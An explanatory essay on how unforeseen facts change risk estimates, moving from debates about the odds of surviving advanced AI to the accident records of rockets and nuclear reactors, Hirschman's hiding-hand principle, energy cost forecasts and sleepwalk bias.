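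Pope could imagine that making sense only for someone who started out, before looking at any details, by giving humanity a one-in-a-million chance of surviving advanced AI. If that person then found enough encouraging details to raise the figure to one in 10,000, an error among those details would be bad news. Pope saw nothing else in Yudkowsky's writing to suggest that he had reasoned this way.

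There is some evidence that people have overestimated difficulty in machine learning. In an argument with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that a complicated training scheme would work at the first attempt. He said that if it could, generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other to produce realistic images, would have worked at the first attempt too. Pope found that, according to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, GANs did work at the first attempt, in less than 24 hours. Pope also recalls that experts in learning theory wrongly expected very large networks to memorize their training data and fail on anything new, for theoretical reasons that looked sound.

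A commenter on the post accepted the GAN case as a point against Yudkowsky, but had heard rumours that many people had tried similar ideas and failed before Goodfellow succeeded. Researchers seldom publish failures, so the attempts people hear about are an unusually lucky sample. The learning theorists' mistake is harder to explain this way, since a whole field shared the prediction and the networks' results publicly contradicted it. Their mistake shows that experienced pessimists can be wrong about whether a machine learning method will work. The two sides disagree about whether such pessimists can also be wrong about making the result safe.

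### One critical try

One of the *Bankless* hosts remarked that the alternative to a good surprise was a rocket that blows up. Yudkowsky answered that in this case the rocket would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had worried that a nuclear explosion might do this, but went ahead after calculating that it was extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky compared AI to a material that produces gold in small heaps but ignites the atmosphere if the heap is too large, when nobody can calculate how large that is. A *critical try* is the first attempt whose failure would leave nobody able to make another.

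In April 2023 SpaceX launched its new Starship, which exploded before reaching orbit, and Yudkowsky cited the failure on Twitter. The blogger Zvi (2023), in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, explained that Yudkowsky meant aligning a superhuman AI would be like getting Starship into space and safely back to its pad on the first flight, and that humans are not able to do that kind of thing.

Most readers took it as criticism of SpaceX and objected that the company had no need to succeed the first time, since nobody was aboard and what the engineers would learn justified the risk of a failed test. Another commenter added that organizations that can tolerate failure will take on harder work until they sometimes fail. Their failures therefore reflect how much risk they were willing to accept rather than how well they could do if they had to succeed.

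One commenter on Zvi's post accepted the whole analogy but rejected the conclusion. He supposed that deploying a powerful AI safely is exactly as hard as flying a rocket correctly the first time, when it has twice the thrust of anything tested before, and asked how much more this would cost than learning from crashes. An extra 10% would be manageable. Doubling the cost would be a problem, but nothing close to doom, and a tenfold cost would give governments a hard political task. Starship's explosion shows only that a flawless record would have cost SpaceX somewhat more, perhaps 1% or 10%. To predict disaster, Yudkowsky must also claim that the extra cost is enormous for AI, and most people who reject the analogy reject that claim.

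Somebody replied that he was greatly underestimating the cost. Even on a generous assumption, cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% would take ten times the budget and time, and cutting it to zero would take an infinite amount. By that rule, a project with a 90% chance of failing could reach 45% by doubling its budget, but would need ten times the budget to reach 9% and a hundred times to reach 0.9%. How much the single try matters therefore depends on how safe the project has to be. If failure would kill everyone, reducing its chance from 90% to 45% is not a useful improvement for anyone who could choose not to launch.

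The first commenter's main complaint was that people confuse having no second chance with having no chance to experiment. Engineers with one launch can still test engines on the ground, fly smaller rockets and heat tiles in a furnace. Suppose a rocket has ten independent parts, each with a 90% chance of working. The chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If ground tests uncover enough unknown facts before the launch to raise the figure to 99% for eight of the parts, and the other two can only be tested in flight, the chance of success rises to 0.99⁸ × 0.9², or about 75%.

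Yudkowsky accepts that experiments are possible. In the interview he said that people could run ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released a few months earlier, any number of times without destroying the world. But he claims that what they learn from weak systems may stop being true of strong ones. In a discussion of *AGI Ruin*, one commenter proposed increasing the power and independence of AI systems a little at a time and using each version to help supervise the next. Another answered that some abilities arrive in jumps. A student can memorize a slightly larger multiplication table every week, but once she understands how multiplication works, she can suddenly multiply numbers of any size. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, there may be no small step between the last safe system and the first dangerous one.

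Gradual testing also needs time, and a careful developer may not have it if a careless competitor is six months behind. Zvi describes a possible way out, in which aligned systems nearly as powerful as the first one to fail already exist and can contain it, making the failure damaging but survivable.

Starship also shows that builders may not know which try is the critical one. SpaceX launched before the proper pad was ready because nobody wanted to wait, and it treated the flight as one test among many. The explosion and the shattered pad spread debris further than the company had projected, and the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Starship until it had investigated. Zvi did not think the regulator would end the programme, but he pointed out that it could have.

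### Where the estimate starts

Even for someone who accepts all four premises, their effect depends on the initial estimate of a plan's chance of success. An estimate of 95% can fall by up to 95 percentage points but rise by at most five, and these limits are reversed for an estimate of 5%.

Let s be the chance of success according to the model, and u the chance that some fact missing from the model disrupts the plan. Let r be the chance that a disrupted plan succeeds anyway. Then

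overall chance of success = (1 − u) × s + u × r

The disruption lowers the estimate only if r is smaller than s. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disruption and a disrupted plan always fails, as in the lock with every dial set correctly. The plan that looked 95% likely to succeed now has a 76% chance, so its risk of failure rises from 5% to 24%, almost five times as high. The plan that looked 5% likely to succeed now has a 4% chance, so its risk of failure rises only from 95% to 96%.

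If a disrupted plan has a 10% chance of succeeding instead of none, the confident estimate falls from 95% to 78%, while the gloomy one rises from 5% to 6%. Disruption can't much reduce the chances of a plan that is already very likely to fail, and it may create a way to succeed that nobody had planned.

A plan with a low chance of success has more room to improve than to get worse, but that does not make improvement likely. Like the woman in the boat, someone who gives a plan a 5% chance can expect mostly bad surprises. Those surprises are no reason to lower the estimate if the person allowed for them when choosing it.

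The rocket argument is therefore a good reason to distrust confidence in a plan, but it does not justify near-certainty that the plan will fail. Anyone who is almost certain of failure must be relying on other arguments, such as a claim that current training methods cannot control what an AI system wants. Unknown facts could raise Pope's estimate of doom, which was around 5% in 2023, much more than Yudkowsky's. If Pope accepted a 20% chance that an unknown fact would disrupt the alignment methods he relied on, and thought that disrupted methods would still succeed half the time, his estimate would rise from 5% to 14%.

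## Predicted and actual accident rates in rockets and reactors

Analysts have built detailed risk models of rockets and nuclear reactors, and both have had enough accidents to compare with the predictions. Benjamin and colleagues made this comparison for NASA and concluded that in a complex system with little or no operating experience, the unknown and underappreciated risks together are typically about four times as large as the known risks. If a model gives a new rocket a 1% chance of disaster from known causes, the real chance would be about 5%.

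The study addressed a practical gap, since space agencies and nuclear regulators routinely require builders to hold reserves for cost, schedule and weight, but not to add a margin to their risk estimates. In its report for 2014, NASA's safety advisory panel warned that the actual risk of the agency's new moon rocket and capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights.

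### The Space Shuttle

Between 1982 and 2010, estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle crew on a single flight ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 35. In 1982 the consultants J. H. Wiggins Co. relied on engineering judgement and estimated the chance at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax relied more on failure data and got about 1 in 35. The first in-house model, in 1995, covered only some of the Shuttle's systems and gave 1 in 131, and an unpublished analysis in 1998 gave 1 in 234. Full models built after the loss of Columbia in 2003 gave between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90. The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011 and lost two crews, or about one in every 68 flights.

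The risk changed a great deal over those flights. T. Hamlin and colleagues used the last full model, which included the lessons of both accidents, to recalculate the risk of each past launch based on the design NASA was flying at the time. They put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. The redesign after the Challenger accident in 1986 cut the risk by about 40%. To comply with a safety directive, NASA later stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external tank. The new foam shed so much debris that the risk rose by about 80%. Repairs after the Columbia accident reduced it by about 35%.

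Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a careful analyst would have calculated before either accident. One of them took Hamlin's table and replaced the probabilities of the two kinds of failure that destroyed the Shuttles with the much lower values analysts gave them at the end of the programme. This reduced the estimated risk of the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. The risk in hindsight was about five times what a detailed model would have shown before the 25th flight, which was Challenger's last, and about three times what it would have shown before the 87th.

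Both risk estimates come from a model, since nobody made the lower one at the time. The flight record can't show which is more accurate. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of exactly one loss in the first 25 shuttle flights is 26%, and at 1 in 42 it is 33%, so the one loss that occurred fits the lower estimate slightly better. The case for the higher estimate rests on what engineers later understood about the faults. Before the accidents, they knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold and that foam could hit the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had returned safely and partly because nobody had properly checked the models of foam damage.

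Hindsight also corrects underestimated risks more readily than overestimated ones. After an accident, investigators raise the probability of whatever caused it, but a hazard that the model overrates produces no accident and so no investigation. This may explain some of the fivefold gap. Even without the hindsight figures, the 1982 estimate looks too low, because a risk as high as 1 in 1,000 would give less than a 1% chance of two or more losses in 135 flights. Weatherwax's 1 in 35, by contrast, implies about four losses over the whole programme, twice as many as occurred, although it was still well below the hindsight figure for the early flights.

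*Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding, 2019) attributes much of the optimism in the Shuttle models to their neglect of human error. The models calculate how often components fail, which leaves no obvious place for human mistakes, but accident boards usually trace launch failures to people. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a wrong exponent in the flight software. The staff who checked the software did not understand it well enough to notice, the tests used default values instead of the flight values, and launch-site workers who saw something odd did not follow it up.

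### The first few launches

Benjamin and colleagues compared early launches with the whole record of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among the 15 systems that had flown at least five times, 21 of the first 75 launches (five per system) failed, or 28%. Over all 3,665 launches by the 19 systems, about 7% failed.

Part of this fourfold difference comes from how the averages are weighted. The Russian Soyuz and Molniya family made 43% of the launches, so the 7% mostly describes a few long-lived rockets. A fairer test gives equal weight to each of the 14 systems that flew more than five times and compares their first five launches with their later ones. On the study's own figures, the failure rate still falls by a factor of three, from 27% to 9%.

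Most of these programmes had no risk model, so it is harder to show whether their early failures came from causes that a model would have missed. Benjamin and colleagues inferred the answer from changes in the failure rate. They counted how many launches it took to produce ten failures (19 for the American Atlas, a rate of 53%) and tracked the rate as launches continued. It halved about every 40 flights. They attributed this steep early fall to unknown and underappreciated risks, reasoning that engineers fix such faults as soon as an accident reveals them. They attributed the slower decline afterwards to known risks.

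On that reading, the total risk at the start was about ten times the known risk for Soyuz and Molniya, about three times for Atlas, and about equal to it for Delta. Delta's engineers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of ten launches in its first year, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

A steep fall in failures shows that the builders learned, but they may have known from the start that a rocket might well fail and launched it anyway, as SpaceX did with Starship. Atlas and Soyuz also date from the early Cold War, when both sides were in a hurry. Some unknown share of the early failures therefore came from risks that a good model of the time would have included.

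Another reason for the gap is that people apply risk estimates for mature rockets to first flights. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) points out that risk models typically describe a mature rocket, whose design errors and installation mistakes engineers have already found and fixed. Such a model may be right about the fiftieth launch and badly wrong about the first, even if its makers know that early launches are more dangerous.

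Cross and Vesely also found a lower rate of early failure than in the older record. They counted 151 first and second flights of "new" rockets since 1980 by developers that already had at least five successful launches, and 15 failed, or about 10%. The developers' experience probably explains part of the difference from 28%, but the "new" rockets include modified versions of old ones, which are easier to get right.

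Their method combines the early record with the mature model instead of guessing at unknown risks:

p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ

Here p₀ is the model's estimate for a mature rocket, pₑ is the failure rate of early flights, and f runs from 1 for an untested design to 0 for a mature one. A new nose fairing gets an f of 1, and an upper-stage engine with a good history on other rockets gets about 0.12. If p₀ were 1%, pₑ were 13% and f were 0.5, the estimate would be 7%.

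### Reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of operation that a reactor's core would melt. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, and Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

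Three accidents are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. At the predicted rate, 15,080 reactor-years should produce 0.75 accidents on average, and three or more would occur about 4% of the time. This is good evidence that the prediction was too low for the world's reactors, but the 90% confidence interval for the actual rate is wide, running from just above the predicted rate to about ten times it.

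Benjamin and colleagues widen their estimate of the ratio to between four and ten, because the first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. But a count that ends soon after an accident gives a high rate. By the mid-2020s, the total had passed 20,000 reactor-years without another core melt, which lowers the ratio to about three.

The ratio also depends on what counts as one accident. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, but the study counts them as one accident because they had a single cause. (A footnote in the study mistakenly lists two reactors and a fuel pool.) Counting each reactor separately would give five core melts by 2012 and a ratio of nearly seven, but it would treat the effects of one tsunami as three independent pieces of evidence.

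A more serious problem is that the Reactor Safety Study modelled American reactors. Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the study's model was sound. American reactors had run for a little under 4,000 reactor-years by the end of 2012 and had one core melt, about five times the 0.2 that the model implied. But that ratio rests on a single accident, which was not very surprising under the model, since it implied about an 18% chance of at least one.

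The causes of the accidents are more informative than the count. At Three Mile Island, the control room instruments didn't show the operators what was wrong, which the Reactor Safety Study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, the operators took kinds of actions that risk analysts did not model at the time. Benjamin and colleagues treat only Fukushima as a known risk, which gives one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted one in 20,000. On this account, the model's estimate was roughly right for the dangers it covered, but its total was too low because it omitted others. However, there were only three accidents, so reclassifying any of them would change the result, and Benjamin and colleagues concede that some people would call Fukushima underappreciated.

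### How much to add

Benjamin and colleagues used these records to draw up guidelines for a *margin ratio*, the unknown and underappreciated risks divided by the known risks. A ratio of 4 means the total risk is five times the known risk.

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Case behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or other cycles of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta, and Soyuz and Molniya after 125 flights |
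| About 1 | Little time pressure; safety ahead of cost and schedule; open management; no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | New technology, with moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, and fairly hierarchical management | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety first and open management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if it had had the later improvements |
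| About 4 | New technology and significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, and fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights; loosely, reactors |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, and very hierarchical management | Soyuz and Molniya, first 75 flights |

"New technology" in the table also covers combining old technology in new ways, enlarging a design beyond what its builders understand, and tight coupling, in which trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are almost inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems because operators cannot follow what is happening. Good management matters because one person often knows something that another needs. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organization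 used metric units and another used imperial. The study found schedule pressure especially important, and both Shuttle investigations cited it.

The guidelines use a ratio rather than a fixed amount of extra risk because a remedy for one danger often protects against others. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage. The photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids, which the astronauts might then repair. The argument fails when a remedy prevents only the kind of accident that prompted it.

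The table's ratios look more precise than the evidence justifies. The table covers a handful of programmes and at least as many conditions, and the programme with the worst management and the most time pressure also had the newest technology, so the effects of these conditions can't be separated. Delta's record suggested a ratio of zero, but the table uses Delta to support a ratio of about one. The study also draws on reliability data for aircraft and electrical equipment, in which the initial risk was up to 12 times the mature risk. It halves this to 6 to allow for improved technology, a correction based on the Shuttle. The study presents the ratios as rough guides and restricts them to cases where the known risk comes from a full model and agrees with experience of similar systems.

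The pattern behind the numbers is more believable, because the way people build these models gives reason to expect it. *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) describes the process. The analyst often has to show that a system meets a safety target. If the first risk estimate is too high, the team looks for protections to add to the design or the model, some of them marginal. Once the estimate is low enough, work on the model slows down. Teams therefore search hardest for missing protections when the estimated risk is high, and stop looking for missing dangers soonest when it is low.

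This bias resembles the optimizer's curse, but it affects models that builders make to win approval. Someone trying to show that a technology is dangerous might instead stop revising a model once its risk estimate is high enough. The rocket and reactor records mostly test builders' models, so they give much better grounds for raising a builder's estimate than a critic's.

### When the model predicts too much

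Surprises have made nuclear weapons tests both safer and more dangerous than predicted. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got about 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they had assumed would take almost no part in the explosion, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which is fusion fuel. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

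Castle Koon followed five weeks later in the same test series. Its designers expected about 1 megaton and got 0.11, because neutrons from the bomb's first stage heated the second stage too early and prevented most of the fusion reaction. Both teams had overlooked effects of neutrons, which made the earlier bomb's yield two and a half times what they expected and Koon's about a ninth.

Bravo counts against the view that an unknown fact will almost never make a device outperform its design, because it produced far more energy than planned from the same fuel. That extra energy caused the harm, so outperforming a design isn't always welcome. Koon produced a smaller explosion than its designers intended, which was a failure for them but safer for everyone nearby. Two tests can't show how often each kind of surprise occurs, but they do show that an error about the physics can make a device either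 more or less powerful than predicted, and that better performance can make it more dangerous.

The best-known case of reactor models overstating risk concerns what happens after a core melts. In 2012 the NRC published *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (SOARCA), a study of severe accidents at two American plants, Peach Bottom and Surry. It found that such accidents would develop more slowly and release much less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated. People nearby would have time to leave, and the risk of early deaths from radiation was essentially zero. An NRC-sponsored study in 1982 had assumed a far larger and faster release.

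SOARCA compares one model with another, so it is weaker evidence than a count of accidents. Fukushima gives it some support, since several reactors there were similar in type to Peach Bottom's and nobody died of acute radiation sickness. Neither result contradicts the finding that core melts are more frequent than the 1975 study predicted, because a model can underestimate the probability of an accident and overestimate its consequences.

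A model that underestimates how often accidents happen can still overestimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose core melts are four times as frequent as a model predicted, but each is only a tenth as likely as predicted to kill many people. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.4 times the model's figure. Most of the NASA study's evidence concerns lost vehicles and melted cores, so it provides little information about later steps, such as whether the damage spreads.

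### Artemis II

By 2026 NASA had become reluctant to state a risk figure. In March it was preparing Artemis II, which would use the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule to send four astronauts around the moon. Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, reported that journalists repeatedly asked two senior managers for the odds. Lori Glaze declined to give a number. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that about half of new rockets succeed on their first flight, and that a programme launching regularly might expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 on its second or third. He placed Artemis II between the two because Artemis I had flown more than three years earlier.

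Even past flights support a wide range of estimates. Honeycutt puts the failure rate for a first flight at 50%, while 5 of the 19 systems in the NASA study (26%) failed on theirs, and Cross and Vesely found 10% for the first two flights of experienced developers. These figures describe different reference classes, and which one fits Artemis is debatable. The rocket used engines and boosters derived from the Shuttle's, which is a reason to expect fewer surprises, but the Orion capsule was newer. The capsule and rocket had flown together only once, without a complete life support system, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (2026).

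The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that Orion's heat shield wore away differently than expected in more than 100 places during the Artemis I flight. The capsule had no crew, so the discovery caused a delay but no deaths. For Artemis II, NASA kept the shield's design and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives NASA's limit for the first two Artemis landings as a 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew between launch and splashdown. This is the most risk NASA will accept, not a prediction. With a margin ratio of 4, the modeled known risk would have to be no more than 1 in 150 to stay within that limit. According to the inspector general's report, Shuttle managers had believed the risk was 1 in 100 when it was about 1 in 10 on the early flights.

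Honeycutt said that NASA had calculated the chances of losing the mission and the crew, but that he was not sure anyone understood what the numbers meant. In the models, meteoroids and orbital debris were ranked as the greatest danger to human spaceflight, yet the damage that destroyed both lost Shuttles occurred during launch, and he wondered whether the ranking could be right. Two accidents cannot prove it wrong, and neither could the flight of Artemis II, which lifted off on 1 April 2026. A mission succeeds 98% of the time if its chance of failure is 1 in 50, and 90% of the time if it is 1 in 10, so someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the launch should raise the probability of the safer one from 50% to 52% after a success.

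## Whether unforeseen remedies make up for unforeseen difficulties

Accident counts reveal dangers that analysts missed but seldom the remedies they missed, because a remedy that works prevents the accident. The economist Albert Hirschman looked for such remedies in the 1960s by studying 11 development projects that the World Bank had financed. In *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967), he argued that project planners tend to overlook both the troubles ahead and their own ability to deal with them.

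Hirschman's main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which began making pulp from nearby bamboo in 1953. About 85% of its raw material came from a variety that flowers once every 50 to 70 years and then dies. It flowered a few years after the mill opened, and the dead bamboo fell apart on its way down the river. The mill imported pulp for a while, then its managers arranged to collect bamboo from villages across the province, cut other timber, and began testing faster-growing plants. He thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

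Hirschman doubted that it was only luck when unforeseen remedies made up for unforeseen difficulties. Every project, he wrote, comes with unsuspected threats and unsuspected remedies. People cannot foresee their own inventions, so they leave them out of their estimates. A planner who saw all the difficulties and none of the solutions would therefore turn down projects that she could have completed. If she underestimates the difficulties to about the same extent, the two mistakes cancel out. Hirschman called this the *hiding hand*. If he was right about projects in general, a risk model that omits both obstacles and remedies may be roughly accurate.

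One of Hirschman's exceptions concerns timing. Colonial administrators in East Africa started the Groundnut Scheme and the Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda at the same time, with similar illusions, and both soon ran into financial trouble. They abandoned the groundnuts after a few years. The industrial boom that was supposed to use the power from Owen Falls never happened, but by then the station existed, so the Uganda Electricity Board built transmission lines to Kenya and to smaller Ugandan towns until it had enough customers. Hirschman argued that people try hardest to rescue a project when they have already put a lot into it. He added that the station's survival did not prove building it had been a good decision.

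### Two thousand projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, tested the idea statistically in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), and made the case again with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had spent 20 years collecting records of 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. He divided each project's actual construction cost by the estimate, and its actual first-year use by the forecast. If the hiding hand were typical, the ratio would usually be higher for use than for cost.

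Unforeseen benefits usually did not make up for unforeseen costs. Costs averaged about 1.4 times the estimate and benefits about 0.9 times. Only 327 projects had both figures. Hirschman's pattern, in which unexpected benefits outweigh unexpected costs, held in 22% of them, and the opposite held in 78%. Railways did especially badly, costing 40% more than planned on average and carrying 34% fewer passengers. There were exceptions, such as Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which went 45% over budget but had benefits 90% higher than forecast.

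Flyvbjerg also explained how Hirschman could have got a different impression from his 11 projects. Many of the managers Hirschman interviewed told him that their projects had failed. Walter Salant of the Brookings Institution warned him privately that his cases were one-sided, and Hirschman admitted that he had wanted to emphasize unexpected successes. Some of those successes didn't last, and the paper mill later failed.

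The 22% counted in Hirschman's favour could, however, include projects in which nothing went wrong, such as one that finished 10% under budget and had exactly the forecast number of users. It therefore does not measure how often good surprises rescued a project. A project can also disappoint its planners and still be worth building. If they expected benefits of twice the cost, and actual benefits were 0.9 times the forecast while actual costs were 1.4 times the forecast, the benefits would still be about 1.3 times the cost. The test does establish that good surprises seldom made up for bad ones when measured against the plan.

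It can only establish this for approved projects, and the optimizer's curse alone would cause some disappointment among those. Projects rejected as too difficult have no costs or users to measure, but Hirschman would expect to find the most overlooked ingenuity in them.

### What counts as a rescue

Three scholars replied in 2018 in the journal that had published the test. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, objected that Flyvbjerg had used a large dataset to judge a qualitative idea about how project managers think. Flyvbjerg answered in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018) that Hirschman had said people "typically" take on projects in this way, which is a claim about frequency. Hirschman used that word in his book, but in the magazine version of the passage he wrote that people "are apt to" do it, which is harder to refute by counting.

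Room (2018) conceded in *The Hiding Hand* that Hirschman had argued his case badly, but thought much of his approach was still valuable. He wanted the test to include a project's wider effects on the economy. Flyvbjerg's reply drew on a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that such effects, where they exist, typically add 10–20% to the benefits. Adding 20% would raise the average benefit ratio from 0.9 to about 1.1, still far short of 1.4. This is a good answer for the roads and railways Vickerman studied, but it is less convincing for projects like the San Lorenzo irrigation scheme in Peru, where long delays gave officials time to rethink the plan and turn it into a pilot for small family farms. Hirschman thought that change had set a new pattern for Peruvian agriculture, an effect that a figure for first-year water use would not include.

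The most detailed reply was *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (Ika, 2018), which argued that a fair test would cover a project's costs and benefits over its whole life. Ika used a survey of World Bank supervisors, who rated 161 projects on a seven-point scale. About 13% of the projects were badly managed but succeeded, and about 3% were badly managed and failed.

Flyvbjerg objected that supervisors remember their projects too favourably, and that Ika's scale favoured success by counting scores of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success. The scale cannot explain the whole result. If supervisors had given both ratings at random, about 24% of projects would have looked like rescues and 18% like double failures, a ratio of four to three, whereas Ika found four to one. Supervisors' favourable memories could explain the rest. So could Ika's choice of projects that were complete or nearly complete,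 which leaves out any that were abandoned, as the groundnut scheme was.

Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, calculated the costs and benefits of 43 dams over a 40-year life instead of relying on memory. Twenty-three of the dams went more than 10% over budget, but 14 of those still produced more value than they cost. On average, the dams cost about 1.5 times as much as estimated and produced about 1.8 times the estimated benefits. The Chukha dam in Bhutan was still worth building even though it hit unexpected geological problems and went 159% over budget.

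This is the best evidence for Hirschman, but it doesn't show that ingenuity saved the dams. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins valued each dam's electricity at the cost of generating it by burning fuel. If fuel prices rose more than the planners expected, a dam would look better without anybody having solved a problem. A dam with a large expected surplus could also still be worthwhile despite an overrun, without any ingenuity. The two economists warn that World Bank projects get more careful appraisals than most, so other dams may have done worse.

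### The planning fallacy

Flyvbjerg attributes many of the disappointments to the *planning fallacy*, a term that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. It is people's tendency to expect their own project to go better than similar projects have, even when they know about those projects. They picture the steps of the plan and forget to ask how such plans usually turn out.

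In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even assuming everything went as badly as possible, they predicted only 49. The psychologists also found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. This error, called the planning fallacy, therefore affects builders' estimates much more than critics'.

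Some low estimates are deliberately misleading. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment", because nobody would approve anything if they knew the real cost. An overrun that the promoters expected isn't evidence of how often unforeseen difficulties arise.

The usual correction for both problems is *reference-class forecasting*. The forecaster collects past projects of the same kind, measures how far their results differed from their estimates, and adjusts the new estimate by the same proportion. Using Flyvbjerg's averages, a forecaster would adjust a railway's estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.4 billion and its estimated daily passengers from 50,000 to 33,000. A planner who wants a better than even chance of staying within budget can use the spread of past overruns to set a higher figure.

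Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins object to a version of this method that corrects the costs but not the benefits. Based on their averages, this could lead planners to cancel worthwhile projects. For example, planners might expect a dam to cost $1 billion and yield $1.4 billion in benefits. If they raised only the cost, by the average 55%, it would come to $1.55 billion and they would cancel the dam. Raising the benefits by the average 81% as well would bring them to about $2.5 billion, enough to justify building it.

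A forecaster who raises a risk estimate to cover unknown dangers, but makes no allowance for unknown remedies, is doing the same thing. The accident record may justify this for rockets. For other technologies, she would need some record of how remedies turned out, and the records of railways and World Bank dams support opposite conclusions.

### Solar panels and acid rain

Solar power, a remedy for climate change, became cheaper faster than forecasters expected. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from models that researchers use to plan for climate change. The projections averaged a fall of 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The actual fall was about 15% a year. Over ten years, those three rates reduce a cost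 by 23%, 46% and 80% respectively.

One cause was that modellers had built in limits on how cheap solar power could become and how quickly it could spread. But solar costs had been falling fairly steadily for decades as production grew, and a forecaster who extended the trend would have done much better. Extending the trend is a form of reference-class forecasting, and here it would have given a more hopeful forecast than the experts did.

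Solar power is famous because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence in the same way as Hirschman's paper mill. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) used a fairer sample, comparing forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies. Both expert and statistical forecasts underestimated progress in almost all of them, and the expert forecasts were further off. Meng and colleagues thought government policies and changing markets were probably responsible. If so, the forecasts allowed for too little reaction by governments and companies to the problem the technology was meant to solve.

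Some rules that protect people have also cost less than predicted. In 1990 the United States limited the sulphur dioxide that power stations could release, to reduce acid rain. Compliance cost much less than forecasters had expected, partly because railway deregulation had made it cheap to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to power stations further east. Deregulation was not intended to reduce acid rain, so this remedy was partly good luck. The case may not be typical. Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, reviewed comparisons of the predicted and actual effects of rules and found both overestimates and underestimates.

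### People who see it coming

Stefan Schubert, a researcher who has worked in philosophy and psychology, argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see. He called this *sleepwalk bias* because the forecasters picture people walking into the danger as if asleep. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of key resources, and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000 because they stored years as two digits.

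Schubert suggested two reasons why people overestimate the risk of disaster. First, it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how millions of people will respond to it. Second, people confuse predictions with warnings. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, and it can be sound even if the disaster never comes. Someone who mistakes it for a prediction will think the risk is higher than the person who gave the warning does. Schubert noted that this confusion may be useful, because a prediction alarms people more than a warning does and so may lead them to prevent the disaster.

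This makes the historical record hard to interpret. Programmers spent years repairing computers before 2000 and little went wrong, but little went wrong in some countries that spent much less on repairs, too. The repairs may have prevented a disaster, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. Forecasters underestimated the response only in the first case. Readers of Schubert's post raised other problems. One pointed out that the Cold War ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart, not when people foresaw a nuclear war and found a way to prevent it. Others named disasters that followed plenty of warning, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. One reader wanted a representative sample of past warnings, without which nobody can say how common sleepwalk bias is.

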